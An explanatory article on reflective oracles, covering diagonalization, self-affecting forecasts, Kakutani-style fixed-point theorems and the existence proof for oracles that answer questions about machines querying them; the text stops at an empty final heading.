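# Reflective oracles: how continuity lets agents make consistent predictions about themselves

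## Why can an agent not simply compute what it will do?

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers yes-or-no questions about the behavior of computer programs, including programs that consult the device while they run. In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that answers a program's question in a single step, and the theory doesn't specify how it works. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the reflective kind to fix a problem in the usual account of rational choice, which assumes that an agent can work out what would follow from each action open to it. Even with unlimited computing power, agents run into trouble with this when the world contains other agents of the same sort that are trying to work out what the first one will do.

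The proposed remedy was an oracle that answers some questions at random. A consistent choice of random answers corresponds to a fixed point, which is a point that a function maps to itself, and the proof that one exists depends on a form of continuity. Later work applied the same idea to markets that set prices on mathematical statements, including statements about the market's own prices.

### A program that does the opposite

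Suppose a program, P, takes the source code of any program, always returns 0 or 1 after a finite time, and is correct whenever the given program outputs 0 or 1. A second program, D, could then fetch its own source code, run P on it, and output the opposite of P's prediction. P would be wrong about D whichever value it returned, so no such P exists. Logicians call this construction diagonalization.

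The first step is possible even though a program cannot contain a full copy of its own text, since that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Instead, the program stores half of its text and rebuilds the rest. It has a block of data and a block of instructions, and the data is a quotation of the instructions. When the instructions run, they write out the quoted text twice, once inside quotation marks (which reproduces the data block) and once without them (which reproduces the instructions). Together, these make an exact copy of the program. Programmers call a program that prints itself a quine, and the technique quining.

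D passes the text to P instead of printing it. Stephen Kleene proved the general result, called the recursion theorem, in 1938. For any computable procedure that takes source code and an input, there is a program that behaves, on every input, exactly as the procedure does when given that program's own source code and the same input. So a programmer can always write "let d be the source code of this program" and be sure that a working version exists. The same technique yields pairs of programs that each have access to the other's code.

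If P returns a forecast, right or wrong, anyone can find D's output by running D to the end. The difficulty arises only for P, because D's output depends on P's forecast. If P works by running the code it receives, then P runs D, which runs P on D, which runs D again, and P never returns a forecast.

### Two machines that know each other's code

D is a contrived program, but agents can behave like it just by trying to win the game of Matching Pennies. Two players simultaneously show heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player wins a dollar; otherwise, the second player wins. Fallenstein and colleagues let two deterministic Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) play this game with unlimited computing power. Each machine has an exact description of the state of the world before play begins, including the other's source code.

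The machines are deterministic, so each one definitely plays heads or definitely plays tails, which gives only four cases. Suppose that each machine also predicts the other correctly and picks the winning reply.

| First machine | Second machine | Winner | Machine that should have switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | first | second |
| heads | tails | second | first |
| tails | tails | first | second |
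| tails | heads | second | first |

In every row, one of the machines loses. If it had correctly predicted the other's coin, it would have shown the opposite face of its own. So no row is consistent with both machines predicting correctly and acting on their predictions.

The first machine has the second machine's code, so it could run that code to predict what the second machine will do. But the second machine's code may begin by running the first machine's code. The simulations then nest without end, and neither machine ever shows a coin. A machine could stop the simulation after a million steps and guess, but then it would lack the perfect prediction that the theory assumes. The economist Ken Binmore described this problem in 1987, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote. He argued that a universal machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while also taking part in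 the game, and that in that sense "perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal."

More powerful machines have the same problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A halting oracle is a black box that can determine this for every ordinary program. A machine with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary opponent M without risk of looping. It builds a variant of M that stops if M plays heads and otherwise runs forever, then uses the oracle to check whether the variant stops. But Matching Pennies is a game between equals, so the opponent also has a halting oracle, and the oracle's answers cover only machines without one.

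A halting oracle also can't be extended to cover machines that call it. If an oracle H were correct about such machines, a programmer could use a quine to write a machine that calls H on its own code, runs forever if H answers that it will halt, and halts if H answers that it won't. H would be wrong either way. There is a stronger oracle for machines that use H, an even stronger one for machines that use that oracle, and so on. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes this as an infinite hierarchy of ever-stronger oracles. A machine at any level can predict machines at lower levels but not those at its own.

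*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers a weaker device, which does not report whether a program halts. It returns the program's output, 0 or 1, if there is one, and may return either digit if the program runs forever. This would be enough for prediction and would remove the risk of an endless loop, but the device cannot predict D correctly. When D calls the device about itself, it always receives a digit, outputs the other one and stops. The problem therefore remains even without endless loops. The forecast must be 0 or 1, and D turns each into the other, so no forecast matches D's output.

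### The published election forecast

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. The function that swaps 0 and 1 has no fixed point. But if forecasts can be probabilities, the corresponding function sends p to 1 − p, which has a fixed point at 1/2. Social scientists thought about self-defeating predictions this way long before anyone applied the idea to oracles.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts were bound to fail, because a forecast with enough authority changes the activity it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes two replies from 1954, *The Predictability of Social Events* by Grunberg and Modigliani, which dealt with prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon, which dealt with elections. Both papers distinguish a private prediction, which has no effect on events, from a public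 one, which does, and conclude that a public prediction can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.

Polls plausibly have such effects. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues) describes a bandwagon effect, in which voters move toward the leading party, and an underdog effect, in which they move toward the trailing one, though estimates of how strong these effects are differ.

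Take an electorate with an underdog effect. Let p be the published forecast of a candidate's vote share, and let the share she then receives be

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p.

If the pollster publishes a forecast of 60 percent, some of the candidate's supporters relax or drift away and she gets 50. If the pollster publishes 50, she gets 55. A forecast of p gives her a vote share of 0.8 − 0.5p, so a correct forecast must satisfy p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p ≈ 0.533. A published forecast of 53.3 percent still influences the vote, but it matches the result.

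The equation had to have a solution because f is continuous and its values stay between 0 and 1. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1, forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal. The curve of f starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal at some point, and that point is a solution. This is Simon's argument as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it, and in one dimension it is the intermediate value theorem.

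Such a point can exist and still be hard to find. In this example, a pollster could reach it by publishing each result as the next forecast: 0.6, 0.5, 0.55, 0.525, 0.5375 and so on, with the error halving each time. This works because the result moves only half as far as the forecast does. Under p → 1 − p, the same procedure alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 forever and never reaches the fixed point at 0.5. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, adds that to solve the equation directly, a forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and may never know it.

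There are also doubts about how widely the 1954 result applies. It assumes continuity, but real vote totals change in whole votes. This is harmless if voters switch one at a time, because some forecast is then off by at most one vote. Jordan (1980) found a more serious limit in *On the predictability of economic events*. In a market economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. Even where there is exactly one fixed point, a forecaster may not want to announce it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers experts paid by a strictly proper scoring rule, a formula under which honest probabilities earn the most as long as the forecast has no influence. When the forecast does have influence, the expert can earn more in some dampened worlds by announcing something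 other than the fixed point.

### Brouwer, a jump, and Kakutani

Brouwer's theorem generalizes the pencil argument to many forecasts at once. It guarantees that a continuous function from a region to itself has a fixed point if the region is a non-empty, compact, convex set in finitely many dimensions. Compact here means that the region is bounded and includes its edges, and convex means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

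None of the conditions can be dropped. Adding 1 to every number on the number line moves every number, because the line is not bounded. Halving every number greater than 0 and at most 1 also moves every number, because the only point that would stay put is 0, an edge that the region doesn't include. A quarter turn of a circle without its interior moves every point, and the circle is not convex.

A contrary program violates the continuity condition. Suppose the program receives a forecast p of the probability that it will output 1, then outputs 1 if p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The actual probability is then 1 for every forecast below 0.5 and 0 for every other forecast, so no forecast is correct. On a graph of actual probability against forecast, the function jumps at 0.5 over the diagonal, the line where the two are equal. So allowing probabilities does not by itself defeat diagonalization,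 as long as the program can react sharply to an exact number.

A forecaster facing such a jump could randomize the forecast, for example by tossing a fair coin to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.51. The program outputs 1 after the first announcement and 0 after the second, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 0.5. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a much broader result: randomized forecasts can pass a large family of statistical checks however abruptly outcomes respond, and a learning algorithm can find them efficiently, which the 1954 papers never showed. He also shows that such forecasts may be of little use, since a forecast can pass every continuous check and explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the coin-toss example, both announcements are badly wrong when made, even though the averages match.

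A different repair is useful for oracles, and it changes the rule only at 0.5. The output is still 1 for forecasts below 0.5 and 0 for forecasts above it, but at exactly 0.5 it can be any probability from 0 to 1. The rule now assigns each forecast a set of permitted outputs, which has one member except at 0.5. A fixed point of such a set-valued map is an input that belongs to its own set, so 0.5 is a fixed point. On the graph, a vertical line now fills the gap and crosses the diagonal.

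Shizuo Kakutani's theorem of 1941 covers maps that assign each point a set of permitted outputs. The region must again be non-empty, compact and convex, in finitely many dimensions. Each point's set of outputs must be non-empty, convex and inside the region. The map needs a closed graph instead of continuity, which means that if a sequence of inputs approaches a limit, and permitted outputs for those inputs also approach a limit, the limiting output must be permitted for the limiting input. Under these conditions, some point belongs to its own set. *A few good choices* (2025) states the third condition as upper hemicontinuity, which is equivalent here when the sets of outputs include their edges. Brouwer's theorem is the special case in which every set has one member.

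The jump shows why both new conditions matter. The original rule permits the output 1 for forecasts of 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999, but only 0 at their limit, 0.5, so the graph is not closed. Allowing just 0 and 1 at 0.5 closes the graph, but {0, 1} is not convex and there is still no fixed point. Meeting both conditions requires allowing the whole interval from 0 to 1 at 0.5. The proof that reflective oracles exist uses an infinite-dimensional version of this theorem.

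### Randomized play

Game theorists filled in jumps of this kind well before reflective oracles existed. A pure strategy picks one action with certainty, while a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the available actions, such as 60 percent heads and 40 percent tails. A Nash equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player, pure or mixed, such that no player would gain by changing only their own.

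In Matching Pennies, let x be the probability that the first player shows heads and y the probability that the second does. If the first player shows heads, she wins with probability y; if she shows tails, she wins with probability 1 − y. Her best reply is therefore x = 1 when y is above 0.5 and x = 0 when y is below. At y = 0.5 the two faces do equally well, so every mixture does too, and her set of best replies is the whole interval from 0 to 1. The second player's best reply is y = 0 when x is above 0.5, y = 1 when x is below, and any value of y when x is 0.5. This is the contrary program's rule with the gap filled, and the player's indifference at x = 0.5 fills it without a separate rule.

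Together, the two rules form a set-valued map on the square of all pairs (x, y). A pair that belongs to its own set consists of mutual best replies, so it is a Nash equilibrium. The only such pair is x = y = 0.5. If y were above 0.5, the first player would always show heads, so the second player would never show heads and y would be 0, which is a contradiction. The other cases lead to contradictions in the same way.

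John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to show that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. The players' mixed strategies, written as lists of probabilities, form a compact convex region. Some action is always best, so the sets of best replies are not empty. A mixture of equally good actions is as good as any of them, so the sets are convex. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so the graph is closed, meaning that if a sequence of strategies and a sequence of best replies to them both converge, the limiting reply is a best reply to the limiting strategies.

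The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a dispute over what the probabilities in a mixed strategy represent. Players may really randomize, by handing the choice to some device, or the probabilities may describe other players' uncertainty about what they will do. A coin lets each of the two machines show heads half the time, but each machine still has to work out that half is the right proportion. If each tries to estimate the other's proportion by running the other's code many times, even the first run never finishes.

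Classical game theory avoids this problem because it treats players separately from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that the description of a game has to list its players, whereas in a physical world players are no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds. They wanted an agent that could treat its opponents as an ordinary part of its surroundings and still reach an equilibrium, so they moved the randomness from the players to the oracle's answers.

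## What is a reflective oracle?

A reflective oracle answers questions about probabilistic oracle machines, which are Turing machines that can also flip a coin with any rational probability of heads and call the oracle. A query consists of a machine M and a rational number p from 0 to 1, and represents the question "Does M return 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no.

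Fallenstein and colleagues first define reflection for machines that halt with probability 1 and return either 0 or 1. An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query about such a machine:

- If M returns 1 with probability above p, the oracle always answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability below p, the oracle always answers 0.

When the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, so the oracle may answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1. An answer of 1 therefore means only that the probability is at least p, and an answer of 0 means only that it is at most p.

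If M makes no calls and returns 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle must answer 1 at p = 0.2 and 0 at p = 0.4, and it may give either answer at p = 0.3. If M does call the oracle, its chance of returning 1 depends on the oracle's answers, so the definition is circular, like an equation with the unknown on both sides. An oracle can be described by an infinite list that gives, for each query, the probability of answering 1. A list describes a reflective oracle if every entry meets the two conditions when the machines' calls are answered according to that list.

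A list of probabilities fully describes the oracle only because separate calls are assumed to be independent, even when they repeat the same query. In Matching Pennies, for example, a player might choose a coin face with a single call. If the oracle always repeated its answer to the same query, the opponent could make the same call, learn which face the player will show, and win every round. With independent calls, the opponent's call doesn't reveal the player's choice.

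### Four small machines

In each of these examples, a machine queries the oracle about itself, using a quine to obtain its own source code. Let x be the probability that the oracle returns 1.

The liar at threshold 1/2 calls the oracle on itself with p = 1/2 and returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, so the machine would always return 0. If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, so the machine would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − x = 1/2, and every reflective oracle must answer this query with 0 or 1 with equal probability.

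The liar at threshold p does the same with p in place of 1/2. By the same argument, 1 − x = p, so x = 1 − p. At a threshold of 0.3, the oracle answers 1 in 70 percent of calls, so the machine returns 1 with probability exactly 0.3, the only value at which the oracle may answer at random.

Now let the machine return the oracle's answer unchanged, again with p = 1/2. It returns 1 with probability x. If x is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1, so x = 1. If x is below 1/2, it must always answer 0, so x = 0. Both are consistent, and x = 1/2 is also allowed because the probability then equals the threshold. So there are three solutions, 0, 1/2 and 1, and the definition gives no reason to prefer any of them. Different reflective oracles can disagree about this machine, and each is right about how the machine behaves when it calls that oracle.

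The last machine calls the oracle twice on itself with p = 1/2 and returns 1 unless both answers are 1. The calls are independent, so the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − x². If this probability were above 1/2, x would have to be 1, and the machine would never return 1. If it were below 1/2, x would have to be 0, and the machine would always return 1. So 1 − x² = 1/2, which gives x = 1/√2, or about 0.707. The oracle's probability is irrational even though the threshold is a simple fraction and the machine flips no coins of its own, so no fixed number of fair coin tosses could reproduce it. If the oracle had to repeat its first answer on the second call, the machine would reduce to the ordinary liar and x would be 1/2.

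### Machines that may never halt

Many programs run forever for some or all outcomes of their coin flips, and it is often impossible to tell which. An early version of the oracle gave useful answers only about machines that were certain to halt whatever the oracle answered. *Multibit reflective oracles* (Fallenstein, 2015) dropped that requirement by treating every machine as if it always produced output.

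Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2. The chance that it returns 1 is 0.3, while the chance that it does not return 0 is 0.5. The extended definition requires a cutoff q somewhere between these two numbers:

P(M returns 1) ≤ q ≤ P(M does not return 0).

The oracle answers 1 for every p below q and 0 for every p above q, and it may answer at random when p = q. If M is certain to return 0 or 1, the two ends of the range coincide and the definition is the same as the original.

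Choosing q divides the probability that the machine never halts between the outputs 1 and 0. With q = 0.36, for instance, 0.06 of the missing 0.2 goes to 1 and 0.14 goes to 0. The resulting probability distribution, 0.36 for 1 and 0.64 for 0, is called the machine's completion. For a machine that always runs forever, any q from 0 to 1 is allowed.

Fallenstein's version also requires a machine's completion to match the completion of the state it reaches one step later. If that step is a fair coin flip, the machine's completion must be the average of the completions of the two possible next states. So if a machine that never halts has a cutoff of 0.8, a second machine that flips a fair coin and then either runs the first machine or returns 0 must have a cutoff of 0.4.

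Completion doesn't reveal whether a program halts. For any ordinary program, we can build a machine that runs it and returns 1 if it halts. If the program halts, the machine's cutoff is 1. If it never halts, the cutoff can be anything from 0 to 1, including 1, so the oracle may give the same answers in both cases.

### Finding the cutoff

The oracle returns only 1 or 0, but a machine can use it to find q to any desired precision. It first queries the oracle with p = 1/2. An answer of 1 means q is at least 1/2, and 0 means q is at most 1/2, so either answer halves the range. The machine then queries the midpoint of the remaining range, and so on. Ten calls locate q to within about a thousandth, and twenty to within about a millionth. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that this search needs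 only the description of the machine in question and never runs it, so the search can't get caught in an endless loop.

A random answer along the way doesn't change the value the search converges to. For the liar at threshold 1/2, the cutoff is 1/2, so the first call is a coin toss. If the answer is 1, the remaining range is 1/2 to 1. Every later midpoint then lies above the cutoff, so every later answer is 0 and the range shrinks toward 1/2 from above. If the first answer is 0, the range shrinks toward 1/2 from below.

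At any finite stage, though, some range remains, and no machine can reliably tell whether q equals a given p. Suppose a machine E could do this, always halting with the right answer. We could then write a program, the liar, that first runs E on its own code with p = 1/2. If E reports equality, the liar returns 0; otherwise, it calls the oracle and returns the opposite of the answer. If the liar's probability of returning 1 were exactly 1/2, it would always return 0, so the probability would be 0. If the probability were anything else, the oracle would give the same correct answer every time, but the liar would make that answer wrong by returning the opposite. Both cases are contradictory, and reflective oracles do exist, so E cannot exist.

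Repeated calls can sometimes reveal that p is the cutoff, because away from the cutoff the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query. A machine could try to exploit this by calling the oracle on itself a hundred times with p = 1/2. If it gets both answers, it returns 0, and if all the answers agree, it returns their opposite. It therefore returns 1 only when all hundred answers are 0, which has probability (1 − x)¹⁰⁰. By the same argument as for the liar, this must equal 1/2, so x, the probability that the oracle answers 1, is only about 0.7 percent. In half of its runs, then, the machine receives a hundred identical answers and has no evidence that p is the cutoff. More calls don't help, because they make x even smaller.

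### Looser answers and larger alphabets

A later definition, in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016), gives the oracle more freedom. It requires only that the oracle answer 1 when M returns 1 with probability above p, and 0 when M returns 0 with probability above 1 − p. For the machine that returns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, the oracle can give either answer at every threshold from 0.3 to 0.5. It could answer 1 at 0.35, 0 at 0.4 and 1 again at 0.45, which no single cutoff would allow. The appendix to the 2015 paper also states its conditions in this looser form, although the oracle it constructs does have a cutoff.

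Without a cutoff, a binary search can end at different points on different runs, so Leike and colleagues define the completion as the average of these end points. Suppose a machine never halts and the oracle tosses a fair coin at every threshold strictly between 0 and 1. The search is then equally likely to end anywhere from 0 to 1, so the completion gives probability 1/2 to each output. Wyeth and colleagues say that the looser definition slightly simplifies the proof that a computer can approximate a reflective oracle, but is hard to extend beyond outputs of 0 and 1.

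They return to the stricter kind and extend it to any finite alphabet of output symbols. They call it a "step" reflective oracle because its answers drop from 1 to 0 at a single point. Each query now also includes a symbol and an input for the machine. Each symbol has its own cutoff, which must be at least the probability that the machine outputs that symbol, and the cutoffs must add up to 1.

The cutoffs form a probability distribution because they are required to add up to 1. Suppose a machine outputs a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and runs forever with probability 0.2. If each cutoff were set separately, they could be as high as 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, since each could include the entire missing 0.2, but these add up to 1.4. Cutoffs of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 divide the 0.2 among the three symbols and add up to 1. Fallenstein's multibit oracle handles longer outputs similarly, by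 answering questions about the probability that a machine's output begins with a given string of bits.

### From truth to probability

The strict inequalities in the definition come from earlier work on a problem in logic. A truth predicate for a language is a formula True that holds of a sentence's name exactly when the sentence is true. Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem of 1936 shows that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate, because it could then express a sentence G that is true exactly when True('G') is false.

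In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to get part of what Tarski ruled out. They worked on it at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop while looking for a way for an AI system to trust successors that reason with the same mathematics. An excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the usual responses to Tarski's theorem. Logicians can discuss truth in a separate, stronger language, or they can leave some sentences neither true nor false. The second approach leaves a great many sentences about the language itself undefined, and no test within the language can identify them.

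The four authors replaced truth with probability. Let P be a function that gives every sentence a probability, and let the language contain a symbol for P, so that sentences can discuss their own probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post that announced the result, states the reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

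The quotation marks show that the inner P is the symbol in the language. In words, if the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two bounds, P assigns probability 1 to the claim that it does. The post also gives the converse form, that if P assigns positive probability to the claim that P('φ') is at least a and at most b, then P(φ) is in that range. This follows from the first form because if P(φ) were outside the range, P would assign probability 1 to its being outside, and so probability 0 to the claim.

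The post's example is a sentence G that says, in effect, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If P(G) were below 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.3, P would assign probability 0 to G. So P(G) = 0.3. P gives probability 0.3 to the claim that P('G') is below 0.3 and 0.7 to the claim that it isn't, just as, for the liar at threshold 0.3, the oracle answers 0 in 30 percent of calls and 1 in the rest.

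This solution would fail if the principle used ≤ instead of <. Since P(G) = 0.3 is at least 0.3 and at most 1, P would have to assign probability 1 to the statement that P('G') is at least 0.3. That statement is the negation of G, so P(G) would be 0, not 0.3. With <, the principle requires probability 1 only when P(G) lies strictly between the bounds, and the oracle's definition has the same form.

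The drawback is that P can't be certain of exact facts about itself. The probability of G is exactly 0.3, but P gives the sentence "P('G') = 0.3" a probability of at most 0.7, because the other 0.3 goes to the claim that P('G') is lower. P is still certain that P('G') is within any positive margin of 0.3, such as a millionth. In a comment on the announcement, one co-author called this a modest limitation and compared it to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons of floating-point numbers. What P is certain of can also differ slightly from what is true. If P is certain that P('φ') is strictly greater than a, it follows only that P(φ) is at least a, just as an oracle's answer of 1 guarantees only "at least p".

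The proof showed that such a P exists but did not give a way to compute it. A reader of the draft pointed out that its main theorem, as stated, covered only sentences that did not mention P, and that for those a function with only the values 0 and 1 would be enough. The proof covered all sentences, so the authors corrected the statement. Values of 0 and 1 are not enough when sentences about P are included, because a sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is below 0.5 cannot have probability 0 or 1.

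*Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014) took the next step, inspired by Christiano's reflection principle and the use of mixed strategies in game theory. It defines a function θ that takes two sentences that cannot both be true. θ equals 0 if the first sentence is true, 1 if the second is true, and any value from 0 to 1 if neither is. Since the sentences may mention θ, they can be true for some choices of θ and false for others. Fallenstein requires that a sentence that is true for one choice of θ also be true for every choice close enough to it. A claim that one quantity is strictly greater than another can meet this requirement, but a claim that they are exactly equal usually does not, since a tiny change in θ can make them unequal.

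The function works as a full truth predicate for sentences that do not mention θ. It is weaker for sentences that do, but Fallenstein argued that it is enough for an agent choosing between two actions. The first sentence is true if one action has strictly higher expected utility, and the second is true if the other action does. If neither is true, the actions are equally good and any value of θ is acceptable.

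The construction used set theory and topology, and Christiano commented that few people could follow it in that form. He proposed a version for computer scientists, which he had discussed with Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked out with Jessica Taylor that April. Its oracle would take a probabilistic oracle machine M and a whole number n, and return a possibly random number within 1/n of the range from P(M returns 1) to P(M does not return 0). Fallenstein simplified the proposal by replacing the approximate number with a yes-or-no question about a threshold p.

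## Why must such an oracle exist, and where does continuity enter?

The liar and the other small machines query the oracle only about themselves, so its answers can be found with a line or two of algebra. In general, machines query one another, and changing one answer can change the behavior of infinitely many machines. To show that all the conditions can hold at once, Fallenstein and colleagues write the whole system as a set-valued map and apply an extension of Kakutani's theorem.

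### Two tables

A candidate solution is a pair of tables. For each machine M and rational threshold p, the first table, called query, gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p). The second, called eval, gives the probability that each machine returns 1. At the start, each entry can be any number from 0 to 1, so most pairs make no sense. For instance, a pair might list a machine that immediately returns 1 as doing so with probability 0.2.

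In the proof, a machine includes the contents of its tapes, so after one step of computation it becomes a different machine with its own entry in eval. We can then define a map f that takes an old pair of tables and gives the set of new pairs permitted by the following rules.

| Next step of M | New eval entry for M |
|---|---|
| Ordinary computation, leading to N | eval(N) |
| Coin flip, leading to N with probability r and otherwise to N′ | r · eval(N) + (1 − r) · eval(N′) |
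| Halt with output 1 | 1 |
| Halt with output 0 | 0 |
| Halt with any other output | any number from 0 to 1 |
| Oracle call on (K, p), leading to N′ if the answer is 1 and N if it is 0 | q · eval(N′) + (1 − q) · eval(N), where q = query(K, p) |

All the values on the right come from the old tables. The new query entry for (M, p) is 1 if the old eval(M) is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. A fixed point is a pair of tables that belongs to its own set of permitted new pairs.

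For the liar at threshold 1/2, only two entries matter, if we skip the steps in which the machine assembles its own source code. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 and e the liar's entry in eval. Each update replaces e with 1 − x, and replaces x with 1 if e was above 1/2, 0 if e was below 1/2, or any probability if e was exactly 1/2. The only fixed point is x = e = 1/2, but repeated updates may not reach it. If both numbers start at 0, the pair (x, e) moves to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0), and then back to (0, 0). So the proof relies on a theorem that guarantees a fixed point without showing how to reach it.

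### Infinitely many entries

Kakutani's theorem applies only in finitely many dimensions, but these tables have infinitely many entries. In 1952, Ky Fan extended the theorem to locally convex topological vector spaces. In such a space, points can be added and scaled, and every neighborhood of a point contains a convex neighborhood of that point. The region must still be non-empty, compact and convex, and each point's set of outputs must be non-empty, closed and convex. The map must also be upper semicontinuous, which here means having a closed graph.

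The set of candidates is convex because averaging two pairs of tables entry by entry always gives numbers between 0 and 1. Whether it is compact depends on how we define closeness between tables. Suppose the nth table in a sequence has a 1 in its nth entry and 0 everywhere else. If we measure distance by the largest difference between entries, any two of these tables are at distance 1, so no subsequence converges. Fallenstein and colleagues instead use the product topology, in which tables converge if each entry converges separately. The sequence then converges to the table of zeros, because each entry is 1 in only one table and 0 in every later one.

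In the product topology, every sequence of candidates has a convergent subsequence. There are countably many machines and rational thresholds, so we can number the entries. We choose a subsequence in which the first entry converges, then thin it out so that the second entry converges too, and so on. Taking the nth member of the nth subsequence for each n gives a subsequence in which every entry converges.

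Having only countably many entries also settles a technical point that Cole Wyeth raised in a comment on Fallenstein's 2015 post. Checking the graph with sequences can replace checking upper semicontinuity only if some measure of distance reproduces the topology. Such a measure exists for countably many entries, and Wyeth and colleagues include this step in their longer proof.

### Checking the map

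Given an old pair of tables, each entry in the new pair either must be one particular number or can be anything from 0 to 1, and the free entries can be chosen independently. The set of permitted new pairs is therefore an infinite-dimensional box, possibly flat in some directions, and is non-empty, closed and convex.

The graph is closed if, whenever a sequence of old pairs converges and a corresponding sequence of permitted new pairs also converges, the limit of the new pairs is permitted for the limit of the old pairs. Each rule for eval either leaves the new entry free or sets it equal to a sum of products of at most three old entries. Sums and products are continuous, so these equations still hold in the limit.

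For query, suppose eval(M) is above p in the limit. Because the inequality is strict, eval(M) is also above p in every old pair from some point on. From then on, the new query entry is 1, so its limit is 1, as the rule requires. The same argument works when eval(M) is below p in the limit. If eval(M) equals p in the limit, the new entries can converge to any number, and the rule permits them all.

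### From a fixed point to an oracle

Fan's theorem now gives a pair of tables that is a fixed point. Let O be the oracle that answers each query according to the query table. It remains to show that eval correctly describes how machines behave when they call O. Fallenstein and colleagues prove by induction that for every machine M and every number of steps T,

P(M returns 1 within T steps) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M returns 0 within T steps).

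For T = 0, no machine has returned anything yet, so the inequalities only require eval(M) to be between 0 and 1. Suppose the inequalities hold for T steps, and let M's next step be an oracle call that leads to N′ with probability q and to N otherwise. The probability that M returns 1 within T + 1 steps is a weighted average of the probabilities that N′ and N do so within T steps, with weights q and 1 − q. Since the tables are a fixed point, eval(M) is the same weighted average of eval(N′) and eval(N). By assumption, the probabilities for N′ and N are at most eval(N′) and eval(N), so their weighted average is at most eval(M). The upper bound and the other kinds of step work in the same way.

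Letting T grow without limit gives

P(M returns 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ P(M does not return 0).

If M is certain to return 0 or 1, the two ends are equal and eval(M) is the probability that M returns 1. The rule for query entries is then the definition of a reflective oracle. If M may run forever, eval(M) is the cutoff in the extended definition, and it splits the probability that M never halts between the outputs 0 and 1. For a program that loops forever without calling the oracle, the rules require only that every state in the loop have the same eval entry, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

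### Answers, not probabilities

The proof uses continuity in two places. One is the rule for oracle calls, in which a machine's entry changes gradually as q changes because the machine receives a random answer from the oracle and never q itself.

Suppose machines could read the oracle's answer probabilities exactly. We could then write a machine C that reads the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (C, 1/2), returns 0 if that probability is 1, and returns 1 otherwise. If the probability is 1, C always returns 0, so the oracle must always answer 0. If the probability is less than 1, C always returns 1, so the oracle must always answer 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no oracle meets the conditions for C. The oracle can't avoid this by randomizing, because it may do so only when C returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and C never does.

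A machine's probability of returning 1 within any fixed number of steps is a polynomial in finitely many of the oracle's probabilities, so it varies continuously with them. Without a time limit, this probability can change discontinuously. Let W be a machine that calls the oracle on (W, 1/2) until it receives a 0 and then returns 1, and let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. If x is less than 1, W eventually receives a 0 and returns 1 with probability 1. If x is exactly 1, W runs forever and returns 1 with probability 0.

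This is why the extended definition gives the oracle some freedom for machines that may not halt. If the oracle had to answer 0 whenever the probability of returning 1 was below p, W would have no solution, because any x below 1 would require x = 1, and x = 1 would require x = 0. Under the extended definition, x = 1 is a solution, because W never halts and any cutoff of at least 1/2 allows the oracle to answer 1 every time. The one-step rules lead to the same solution, since they give eval(W) = (1 − x) + x · eval(W). This holds only if x = 1 or eval(W) = 1, and eval(W) = 1 also forces x to be 1.

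### What happens if ties need a definite answer

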